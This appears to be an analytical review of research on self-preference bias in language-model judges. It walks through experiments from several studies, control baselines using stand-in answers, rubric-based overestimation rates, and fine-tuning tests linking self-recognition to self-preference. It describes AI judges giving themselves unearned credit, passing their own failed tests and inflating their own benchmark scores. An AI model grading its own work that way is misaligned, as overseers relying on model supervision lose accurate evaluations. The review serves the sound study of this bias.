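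GPT-4o is a better test opponent, because a judge can't do well just by choosing its own answers over GPT-4o's. Against GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B's judge accuracy was 76% on MATH500, 60% on MMLU and 42% on MBPP+, compared with averages of 92%, 78% and 77% over all seven opponents. Its legitimate share was still 87% on MATH500, but only 45% on MMLU and 40% on MBPP+. On those last two tests, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two answers was correct, the correct one was usually GPT-4o's. The finding that self-preference is mostly deserved therefore depends partly on the opponents, several of which were very weak.

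### When the judge was wrong

When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest solver of the eleven, chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but on both tests they tended to show this harmful self-preference more often when they were wrong. The relationship was weak on MBPP+. Chen and colleagues see the pattern as a safety problem for anyone who wants capable models to supervise other models.

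A judge's model family seems to matter as much as its strength, at least in maths. On MATH500, all four Llama judges had a harmful propensity between 29% and 40%, while every Qwen and Gemma judge was above 56%. The propensity rose with size among the Qwen models, from about 57% for the three smallest to 86% for the largest, but hardly changed among the Llama models.

The 86% also comes from very few cases. It is the average of 100% against five opponents, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Against Mistral-7B, one of the five, Qwen2.5-72B had a judge accuracy of 98.8%, so it gave at most six wrong verdicts on the 500 problems. The 100% for that opponent is therefore based on at most six cases, but it counts as much in the average as the 53% against GPT-4o.

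The published tables also give Qwen2.5-72B two figures against Phi-3.5 that seem to conflict. Its legitimate share is 100%, which means it never chose its own wrong answer over a right one, but its harmful propensity is also 100%. The most likely explanation is that harmful propensity counts some verdicts that the legitimate share treats as ties. If so, 86% is too high for the formula as written.

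How high a rate must be to look suspicious also depends on how the researchers treated ties. A judge choosing at random would pick its own answer in both orders 25% of the time, or 50% if the researchers split ties evenly. Qwen2.5-72B's figures on MATH500 and MMLU are well above both. Most of the figures for code are between 40% and 68%, which makes it harder to rule out that the judges were largely guessing.

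On MMLU, where models make more mistakes, the result again depended on the opponent. Qwen2.5-72B stuck to its wrong answer 100% of the time against Llama-3.2-1B and 21% of the time against GPT-4o. When a one-billion-parameter model picks the right letter on a question that a model 72 times its size gets wrong, it has often guessed, and its explanation may well be poor. GPT-4o's right answers probably came with better reasons. Some of these cases could also be mistakes in the answer key, which are more likely on questions that a strong model gets "wrong" and a very weak one gets "right".

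### How often judges pass their own failures

A high harmful propensity may only mean that a judge is lenient with everyone, which is why Pombal and colleagues use unrelated models as a comparison. They had twelve models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write answers and then grade one another's work and their own by rubric. For judge J and generator G, the overestimation rate is

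O(J, G) = (criteria that G failed but J passed) / (all criteria that G failed)

and the measure of self-preference is

ratio = O(J, J) / [average of O(J, G) over unrelated models G]

A ratio of 1 means the judge treats its own failures like those of unrelated models. A higher ratio means it is more lenient with itself, and a lower ratio means it is harsher.

One of their sources was LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests. They used 177 recent problems with 5,685 tests and made each test a criterion, so the judge had to decide whether a program would pass it. Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, although 97% of its verdicts were correct.

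Even a ratio as high as 20 can come from a small number of mistakes. Suppose a judge's own code fails 10 tests, and the judge wrongly marks 4 of them as passed. Other models' code fails 1,000 tests, and the judge wrongly marks 20 of those as passed. The error rates are 40% and 2%, which gives a ratio of 20. The judge has made 24 mistakes in 1,010 verdicts on failed tests, and only 4 of them favoured its own code.

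GPT-5's actual rates are close to these. It failed 337 tests, and as a judge it marked 128 of those failures (38%) as passes. For unrelated models, it marked an average of 1.9% of failures as passes. GPT-5 gave about 68,000 verdicts in total, so the 128 mistakes barely affect its accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy | Own failed tests | Share of own failures passed | Share of unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Extra credit to itself |
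| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 337 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 points |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 578 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 853 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 2,095 | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 953 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −0.2 points |

The last column, calculated from Pombal and colleagues' counts, is the difference between the two rates multiplied by the number of tests the model failed, as a share of all 5,685 tests. By this measure, GPT-5's self-preference raised its own pass rate by about two percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick's raised its own by more than seven, even though its ratio was only 1.34, because it failed many more tests and, as judge, marked most of those failures as passes. The ratio shows how differently a judge treats itself, but the effect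 on a benchmark score depends more on the difference in rates and the number of failures.

The second source was IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two of these results as statistically significant. Strong models fail so few of the instructions that there is little to measure. GPT-5 failed 32 instructions and, as a judge, passed 7 of those failures (22%), against 15% for unrelated models. The ratio is 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. If GPT-5 had passed five failures instead of seven, the ratio would have been 1.05.

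Weak judges have a different problem on IFEval, where a judge that passes nearly everything will look fair on this measure. Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of the instructions that unrelated models failed. Its ratio was 1.03, but it could not have exceeded 1.04 even if the model had passed all of its own failures.

### Rubrics against other formats

Pombal and colleagues also used IFEval to compare four judging formats. They used only the nine judges with public weights, because the GPT-5 and Claude models would have cost too much. The judges checked the criteria one at a time, checked the whole list at once, gave a single score for the share of criteria met, or compared two answers directly. To put the formats on one scale, the researchers took pairs in which one model's answer objectively met fewer criteria and counted how often the judge failed to rank that answer lower.

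Self-preference was significantly worse in pairwise comparison than in the other three formats, which differed little from one another. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can recognize its own answer more easily when a rival's is next to it. Checking one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than checking all the criteria together, perhaps because a narrow question makes a failure easier to excuse.

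When judges assessed one criterion at a time, most of these mistakes were mild. A judge that overrated its own losing answer called a tie in at least 88% of cases and declared itself the winner in the rest. In a ranking based on wins, a false tie still hurts the better model, but less than a false defeat would.

### Distorted scores on HealthBench

Pombal and colleagues repeated the rubric test on HealthBench, whose 5,000 medical conversations come with 48,562 criteria written by people. No program can check these, so the reference verdict came from a vote by five judge models, one from each family.

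GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, at 1.54. When the panel had ruled that an output failed a criterion, GPT-5 marked it as a pass 8.3% of the time for its own outputs and 5.4% of the time for those of unrelated models. Several judges had ratios below 1, meaning they were harsher on their own outputs than on others'. Llama 4 Maverick passed 17% of its own failures and 24% of other models', for a ratio of 0.71. The ratio was 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

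Some of these biases changed direction when Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with unrelated models of similar quality. Claude Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. The most extreme ratios stayed on the same side of 1, with Maverick's unchanged at 0.71 and GPT-5's dropping only to 1.38.

The panel's verdicts also reflect some of the judges' own preferences, because every model family has a vote. When the researchers removed a judge's own family from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67, and GPT-oss-120B's rose from exactly 1.00, which would indicate no self-preference, to 1.26.

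Pombal and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark results by taking the score each judge gave each model, subtracting the panel's score, and then subtracting the judge's average difference over all twelve models. The last step removes the judge's general leniency or harshness. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5 too many. Maverick's score for itself was almost the same as the panel's.

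Gemma 3 4B's scores were the most distorted. It overrated itself by 10.9 points and the larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8, and it underrated GPT-5 by 12.5. The panel scored GPT-5, the best model in the study, 23.5 points above Gemma 3 4B, the weakest Gemma model. Gemma 3 4B's errors on itself and GPT-5 add up to 23.4 points, so if it had been the only judge, the two models would have scored almost the same.

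Few people would choose such a small model as their judge, so GPT-5's 4.6-point bonus is more worrying in practice. It did not affect first place here, because the panel already had GPT-5 eight points ahead of the runner-up. In the middle of the table, though, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 30B were within 1.5 points of one another, and a 4.6-point bonus would have put any of them above the other two.

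### Which criteria are most exposed

Self-preference was stronger on some kinds of criteria than on others. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to about 212,000 verdicts on HealthBench criteria that the outputs had failed, to find which features raised the odds of a wrong pass more when a judge graded its own output than when it graded another model's.

The largest effect was for criteria about communication, where the odds rose by an extra factor of 6.5, though this estimate is very rough (95% interval about 1.1 to 38). The factors for emergency referrals and global health were 2.2 and 2.1. Negative criteria describe a flaw, such as being too wordy, so an answer avoids a penalty if the judge overlooks the flaw. These criteria had a small but fairly consistent effect of 1.08.

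The regression only partly supports the idea that vague criteria increase self-preference. HealthBench also sorts its criteria by the quality they test, and those for "communication quality" showed no extra self-preference, with a factor of 0.97. The length of the criterion made no difference either.

Answer length did seem to matter. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio for all twelve judges was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own programs and 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10. Pombal and colleagues think longer outputs are harder to evaluate, so it is unclear whether judges favour themselves or just miss mistakes that are hard to see.

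### A judge that still believes its own answer

A model that makes a mistake when writing an answer can make the same mistake when judging one, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it mistook pieces of wood for beehives. This can also happen on questions with a right answer. If outdated training data leads a model to answer that Jupiter has the most known moons, it will also choose Jupiter over the correct answer, Saturn, no matter who wrote each answer.

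Chen and colleagues would count this as harmful self-preference. It does harm the rival, but the judge has shown no preference for itself.

A judge could reach the maximum score without any favouritism. If it ignored authorship, solved each problem again the same way and picked the answer that matched its result, it would choose every one of its own wrong answers. Its harmful propensity would be 100%, higher than Qwen2.5-72B's 86%. This explanation also fits the trend with model size, if stronger models are more consistent and so more likely to repeat a wrong answer.

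Other work suggests that judges often do repeat their mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models as problem solvers on nine tests with checkable answers, and had 21 of them also check solutions. The checker saw one solution at a time, reasoned in writing and declared it correct or incorrect. Compared with weaker solvers, stronger ones approved a larger share of the incorrect solutions written by themselves or by models in the same family, but were slightly better at rejecting incorrect solutions from other families.

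Lu and colleagues also measured what a check is worth. If a model keeps producing solutions until the checker accepts one, the long-run gain is

gain = (share of accepted solutions that are correct) − (share of all solutions that are correct)

If a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right solutions and 30% of its wrong ones, then 54 of every 66 accepted solutions are right. That is 82%, a gain of 22 points. If the checker accepts 80% of the wrong solutions instead, the gain shrinks to 3 points. In the study, models gained least from checking their own work and most from a checker from another model family. Some of the newer models may have had little left to gain because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen 3 models' solutions, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

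Pombal and colleagues' ratio partly answers the objection, but the failures it compares may not be equally hard to spot. GPT-5's programs rarely fail, and when they do, the bug is likely to be subtle. To check, the researchers grouped the answers by how accurately the twelve judges had graded them. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in the groups that the judges found hard, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

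They then recalculated the ratios within groups of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four main groups, and zero in the easiest, where it passed none of its own failures. Difficulty explains some of the 20.15, but far from all of it. The result for GPT-oss-120B is less clear. Its ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.1 and 2.0 in two of the harder groups but was above 8 in another. It also passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 20% of its own. That difference could come from a preference for its model family or from GPT-5's bugs being harder to spot, but not from a preference for its own outputs.

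As a stricter check, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5's program and one other model's had failed. As the judge, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison used between 200 and 250 tests.

Even this doesn't answer the objection. Suppose a problem asks for a list in ascending order, but GPT-5 misreads it and writes a program that sorts the list in descending order, which fails the test. Claude's program sorts the list correctly but crashes on an empty list, so it fails the same test. When GPT-5 judges the two programs, it passes its own because it still misreads the problem, but it easily detects that Claude's will crash.

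Separating the two explanations requires giving the judge a wrong answer that it did not write, for the same problem and ideally with the same mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran Chen and colleagues' test in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's.

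## Control tests that replace the judge's answer with another model's

Suppose a model gets a maths problem wrong and then has to compare its solution with a correct one. The problem was hard for it to solve, so the two solutions are probably also hard for it to judge. If it can't tell which one is right and has to guess, it will choose its own wrong solution about half the time. Those votes could be mistaken for self-preference, although authorship had nothing to do with them.

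Roytburg and colleagues argue that a judge that can't answer a question correctly may also have to guess when choosing between two answers to it. Their control, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement as often as it voted for its own answer, it isn't favouring itself.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

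To see why they look only at wrong answers, it helps to split the bias into two parts. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, according to the reference verdict. Let p_R be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and p_W the same probability when it is worse. The share of votes that the judge gives itself is

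a × p_R + (1 − a) × p_W

It deserves a share of a, so

bias = (1 − a) × p_W − a × (1 − p_R)

The first term, unearned credit, comes from the judge's votes for its own answer when the other was better, and the second, unrecognised merit, comes from its votes against its own answer when that answer was better.

For example, suppose that the judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and that it votes for itself with probability 0.9 when its answer is better and 0.5 when it is worse. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The bias is the difference, 0.14, because the judge votes for itself in 74% of comparisons but has the better answer in 60%. But guessing would also produce a probability of 0.5, so all of the unearned credit could come from guesswork.

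The two terms can also cancel. If the judge's answer is better 80% of the time and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, each term is 0.08 and the bias is zero, even though the judge votes for 40% of its own worse answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore study p_W by itself. This measure is close to the harmful self-preference propensity of Chen, Wei and colleagues, but uses the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. A judge that favours itself probably also does so when its answer is better, but a test on wrong answers can't detect this.

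### Subtracting the votes for a stand-in

The control starts with a question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's. The researchers look for other models whose answers to that question also lost to that opponent. They show the judge one of these stand-in answers next to the opponent's answer, in both orders, and record the probability that it votes for the stand-in. If several models qualify, they average the results. The measure for each question is

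d = (probability of voting for its own wrong answer) − (average probability of voting for a stand-in's wrong answer)

Both terms use the same question and opposing answer. A paired t-test then checks whether the average of d is above zero by more than chance would explain.

On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%. For the stand-ins' wrong answers, the average was 42.7%, a difference of 19.3 points. More than two-thirds of the apparent harmful self-preference therefore also occurred when none of the answers were its own.

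When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong answers with right answers from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B, it voted for its own 99.6% of the time. When stand-ins' wrong answers replaced its own, it still voted for them 87.4% of the time, so it rejected the small model's right answers almost regardless of who had written the alternative. Poor explanations from the small model or mistakes in the answer key would have this effect, and subtracting the second rate from the first removes most of it.

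Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part of the measured self-preference that the control removes to the judge's uncertainty, but a judge that picks the wrong answer 87% of the time isn't guessing. The control removes anything that affects the judge's own answer and the other models' answers equally, including confident mistakes.

They offer a second argument for uncertainty, based on the entropy of the votes. If p is the probability of voting for one of the answers, the entropy is

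−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is 1 when the judge is evenly split and about 0.47 when it votes 90 to 10. Judges that were uncertain about their own wrong answers were also uncertain about the stand-ins', with a correlation of 0.85. Roytburg and colleagues argue that if self-preference were driving the votes, replacing the judge's own answer should have changed its confidence. This is weak evidence, because a judge could vote for its own wrong answers 70% of the time and the stand-ins' 30% of the time, and the entropy would be the same in both cases.

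### Four earlier studies with the control added

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. They report 37,448 comparisons, but the cases in their main results table add up to only about 23,400. They took the tests in maths, multiple-choice questions and Python programming from Chen, Wei and colleagues. The study by Chen, Wang and colleagues provided the tests in open-ended instructions, German-to-English translation and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The news summaries came from Panickssery and colleagues, and the reading test, QuALITY, came from a 2025 study by Mahbub and Feng on disguising authorship.

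The table gives some of the results. The stand-in column is the first percentage minus the difference.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answers | Votes for stand-ins' worse answers | Difference (points) | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
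| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 | 45 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TruthfulQA | 28.9% | 16.6% | +12.3 | 283 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, translation | 31.0% | 27.9% | +3.1 | 543 |
| Llama 4 Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 | 2,146 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Roytburg and colleagues describe their headline figure of 89.6% in two different ways. In the paper's introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. On the conference's page, they write that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

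The main results table supports the first description better. For each combination of judge and task, I divided the votes for the stand-ins by the votes for the judge's own answers. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, this gives 42.7 / 62.0, or 69%. The plain average over the 50 combinations other than news summaries is 89.6%, so judges voted for other models' wrong answers about nine-tenths as often as for their own. This figure is an average of ratios, not a share of instances. About half of the combinations still showed a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answers.

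The percentage can also hide a fairly large bias. Even after a 69% reduction, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 1.45 times as often as for the stand-ins'. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites the result, in rounded form, when it suggests that apparent self-preference may be largely a measurement artefact. That description fits the average judge in these experiments reasonably well, but it fits the largest Qwen models poorly.

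### Where a preference remained

On MATH500, the set of maths problems, seven of the eleven judges voted for their own wrong answers no more often than for those of the stand-in models. Only Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B had a statistically significant preference for their own wrong answers.

On MMLU, seven of the eleven still did, and among the Qwen2.5 models the preference grew with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 10.3 for 7B, 12.9 for 14B, 17.1 for 32B and 19.3 for 72B. Among the Llama judges, the 3B model voted for the stand-ins' wrong answers more than for its own, while Llama-3.3-70B had the largest preference of all. Roytburg and colleagues suspect that training has led models to favor certain persuasive styles, but they don't test this.

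Some preference also remained on tasks without a checkable answer. All three judges on TruthfulQA favoured their own worse answers by 9 to 12 points, and the same three did so in translation by 3 to 8 points. On the open-ended instructions, the smallest Qwen models showed no such preference, but the 14B and 32B models favoured their own worse answers against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by 9.2 and 11.9 points. These two voted for their own worse answers less than 25% of the time, compared with almost 50% for the smallest models, so the raw rate made the larger models look fairer. But most of the smaller models' votes for themselves were probably guesses.

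The same thing happened with Python code, where Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates of the eleven judges (25.8%) but the largest preference after the subtraction. Using the raw rates to decide which judges needed correcting would have meant starting with the wrong ones.

### Negative results on news summaries

On both news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for their own losing summaries about half the time and for other models' losing summaries 67% to 70% of the time, a difference of 18 to 23 points. This is surprising because the original experiments had found that both models preferred their own summaries.

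This doesn't show that they are biased against themselves, because the control requires only that both summaries lose to the same opponent, and one can lose by much more than the other. If the opponent's summary deserves an 8 out of 10, GPT-4's deserves a 5 and the stand-in's deserves a 7, a fair judge will mistakenly pick the stand-in's summary over the opponent's more often than it picks GPT-4's. GPT-4's stand-ins were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, which are all newer than GPT-4 and may well write better summaries.

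The reference verdicts are another possible cause. GPT-5.2, which comes from the same developer as both judges, determined which summaries had lost. If it favors that developer's models, it would count GPT-4's summaries as losers only when they were clearly bad, and good summaries by other companies' models would lose more often. The "equally bad" stand-ins would then be better than the GPT-4 summaries they replaced, and GPT-4 would be right to prefer them.

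The 89.6% figure excludes these four combinations of judge and dataset. Including them would raise it to 93.5% and make self-preference look even rarer, but they are the least trustworthy comparisons.

### Two copies of one model share their answers

Even with the control, a judge might favour its own wrong answer over a stand-in's because it still judges that answer correct. In an April 2024 comment on a forum post by Panickssery and colleagues, a reader called jimrandomh argued more generally that two copies of one model are more likely to give the same answer than two different models are, so one copy is more likely to approve the other's work. jimrandomh added that the same would happen with one person on two occasions.

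This could produce a large difference in the control test without any favouritism. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, the judge wrote B and the stand-in wrote D. When the judge considers the question again, it arrives at B 80% of the time. It then picks B when the options are B and C, and guesses when they are D and C, because neither matches its answer. The other 20% of the time it reaches no answer and guesses. It would pick its own B with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the stand-in's D with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The difference is 40 points, twice what Qwen2.5-72B showed on MMLU.

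Using only stand-ins that also answered B fixes this. The judge's tendency to favour B then helps both answers equally, and only the explanations differ. Roytburg and colleagues ran this check on the maths, multiple-choice and programming tasks. In a separate check, they used only the two stand-ins whose overall accuracy was closest to the judge's. The table shows the average difference over the three tasks in percentage points, with its standard error.

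| Judge | All stand-ins | Same wrong answer as the judge | Two stand-ins closest in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 ± 1.7 | +7.9 ± 2.5 | +7.9 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 ± 1.7 | +11.8 ± 2.4 | +3.9 ± 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 ± 1.8 | +13.5 ± 2.3 | +2.1 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.1 ± 1.9 | −0.1 ± 2.5 | +2.7 ± 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 ± 1.8 | −4.1 ± 2.7 | +3.2 ± 3.8 |

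When another model's wrong answer matched the judge's, three of the eleven judges, all large models, still clearly favoured their own. Qwen2.5-72B's preference fell by about five points, so shared answers may explain part of it, but they don't explain the preference of Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.3-70B.

The remaining effect may not be a preference for the judge's own text. Two models can reach the same wrong number through different mistakes, and the judge may repeat only its own mistake when grading. In programming, it is also unclear what counts as the same wrong answer, because there is no letter or number to match.

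### Stand-ins that are too weak or too similar

The check on accuracy is more damaging than Roytburg and colleagues suggest when they describe its results as consistent with the others. The preference shrank for all three large judges that had shown one, and only Qwen2.5-72B's was still about two standard errors from zero.

Few of the models in these experiments are as strong as Qwen2.5-72B, so most of its stand-ins are weaker. A weaker model's wrong answers are probably easier to spot, so a good judge will reject them more often than its own wrong answers, which look competent. On MMLU, the difference grows with the size of the judge, and this effect would produce that pattern even if no judge favoured itself.

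Roytburg and colleagues defend their matching by reporting a correlation of 0.85 between how often the judges' answers beat the opponents' and how often the stand-ins' did. This is good evidence that the stand-ins are suitable on average, but weaker evidence for the strongest judges, for which suitable stand-ins are hardest to find. Nobody has yet matched both the wrong answer and the ability of the model that gave it.

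Other stand-ins may resemble the judge too closely, which would hide real self-preference. If Qwen2.5-72B favours any answer written in the Qwen style, it will also favour Qwen2.5-32B's wrong answers, and the subtraction will remove much of the bias the test is meant to find. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own family changed the average difference by only about 0.3 points. But models from different companies can also be alike, and *Who Judges Matters* cites earlier work that found judges favour models that behave similarly to them. The control makes such similarity more likely because it selects models that failed the same questions as the judge.

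Some results also come from few cases. Strong judges make few mistakes, so Qwen2.5-72B's result on MATH500 is based on 20 cases, and its difference ranges from 5 to 39 points depending on the opponent. The open-ended tasks have hundreds of cases, but their reference verdicts come from a vote of three models. Pairs of these models agreed with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, so some of the answers that the vote marked as worse were probably better.

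### Newer judges

Almost all of the judges in these experiments are from 2024 or earlier, and the 89.6% figure doesn't carry over to newer models in the one study that allows a similar calculation. In the programming tests of Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. The method behind the 89.6% figure would therefore remove only 5% of GPT-5's apparent self-preference.

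That comparison is less strict because the models didn't fail the same tests. Even within groups of similar difficulty, at most 14% would disappear in the three harder groups. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share varied from 36% to 75%.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of subtraction on 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers paired answers to the same question whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in these supposedly equal pairs, then subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that included none of that judge's answers.

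A judge that guesses would look fair on this test, so Yang and colleagues kept only judges that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Among these judges, stronger models often showed more self-preference, much as the larger Qwen models had on MMLU.

The weak point is again how answers are matched for quality. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the largest gap at which two answers count as equal. In a check on deliberately close cases, three human experts agreed with the scores 79.8% of the time on whether two answers were equally good. If a strong model's answers are slightly better than their scores suggest, and the model notices this when judging, the test would count its correct choices as bias.

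## Whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it

Subtracting a judge's votes for other models' wrong answers measures how much self-preference remains, but does not identify its cause. One possible cause is that the judge recognises its own text and therefore favours it. Panickssery and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024, and most later work on the causes of self-preference either builds on their experiments or disputes them.

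### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM, which contains BBC articles, and CNN/DailyMail. Each article came with a summary written by a person, one sentence long in XSUM and three or four short lines in CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 7B each wrote another summary of every article. The researchers gave all the summaries the same punctuation and capitalisation so that formatting would not reveal the author.

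Each model then saw its own summary next to one it had not written, with neither labelled by source. In one request it had to say which summary it had written, and in another which was better. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer and averaged it over the two orders in which the summaries could appear.

GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all did better than chance overall, and all found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. GPT-4 found Llama 2's summaries no easier to rule out than GPT-3.5's, although one would expect Llama 2, the weaker model, to write less like GPT-4.

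The task was harder when the models saw one summary at a time and had to say whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart, in that it gave "yes" somewhat more probability when the summary was its own. It nearly always answered "no", even for its own summaries.

The models also preferred their own summaries. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 when it compares them with GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 on the same pairs. If the two judges agreed about quality, these probabilities would add up to 1. They add up to 1.3, so on at least some articles both models must be favouring their own summaries. Every pair of models in the study had a sum above 1.

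### Training models to recognise themselves

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognition drives preference by changing how well models recognised their own text and measuring how much they preferred it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples. Each example showed an article and two summaries, and the model learned to reply with the number of the summary it had written. After training on 500 articles, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time on 500 other articles.

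Their preference for their own summaries rose too. Across versions trained on different numbers of examples, preference increased linearly with recognition. Training on one news collection had the same effect when the models were tested on the other, so they had not simply memorised the articles.

Fine-tuning might change a judge's preferences regardless of the task it is trained on. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies of the two models on five unrelated tasks: choosing the longer summary, choosing the one with more vowels, choosing the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. When self-preference was plotted against self-recognition, these copies fell on the same line as the others.

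They also tested whether the causation could run the other way. If fine-tuning had taught the models to write better summaries, they could have recognised their work by its quality, and a preference for it would be fair. But judges slightly preferred the summaries that the models had written before the training, giving the new ones an average of 0.46. (Some of the fine-tuned models wrote much worse, with summaries that contained only the characters "1" and "2".)

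In a last experiment, the researchers told the judge who had written each summary, and sometimes swapped the names. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the name was false. Swapping the names made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2. Later studies of such labels, covered in the next section, have found results that are just as mixed.

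### Why the fine-tuning is not proof

Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence. They write that proof would need tools that did not yet exist for inspecting a model's internal workings. They had no independent measure of which summaries were better, and they tested only one kind of task. Their main result shows that models better at recognising their own summaries also prefer them more, but not that a judge prefers a particular summary because it has recognised it.

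A less interesting explanation also fits the straight line. Both questions used much the same format, giving the model an article and two summaries to choose between. A model trained on hundreds of examples to give the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. It would then score 90% on both questions without assessing quality.

The control tasks do not rule this out, because models trained on them would fall on the same line if they answered both questions out of the same habit. A model trained to pick the longer summary might do so for both questions, which would make its recognition and preference scores equal. A model that always answers "1" scores exactly 0.5 on both when its scores are averaged over the two orders of the summaries.

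The results from before fine-tuning are another reason for caution. For each judge, Panickssery and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ, a correlation between −1 and 1, between its confidence that it wrote a summary and its confidence that the summary was better. On XSUM, the correlation was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for Llama 2. Recognition can't explain Llama 2's figure, because it could barely recognise its own summaries. More likely, it answered both questions on the same basis, perhaps by claiming to have written whichever summary it liked more.

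The preference itself is also less certain now, because it disappeared on these summaries in a control test by Roytburg and colleagues. However, the stand-ins used in that test may have been too good.

### Measuring self-recognition in other models

If models can't recognise their own writing, recognition can't be why they favour it. The evidence on whether they can is mixed, and the results depend heavily on how researchers ask them.

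In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write "security questions", based on those used to check people's identities, and tested whether each model could pick out its own answers. None did so consistently. The models seemed to choose the answer they judged best, whichever model wrote it, and they largely agreed on which models gave the best answers. Llama 2 may have been doing the same with its summaries. A strong model could therefore appear to recognise itself simply because its answers are good.

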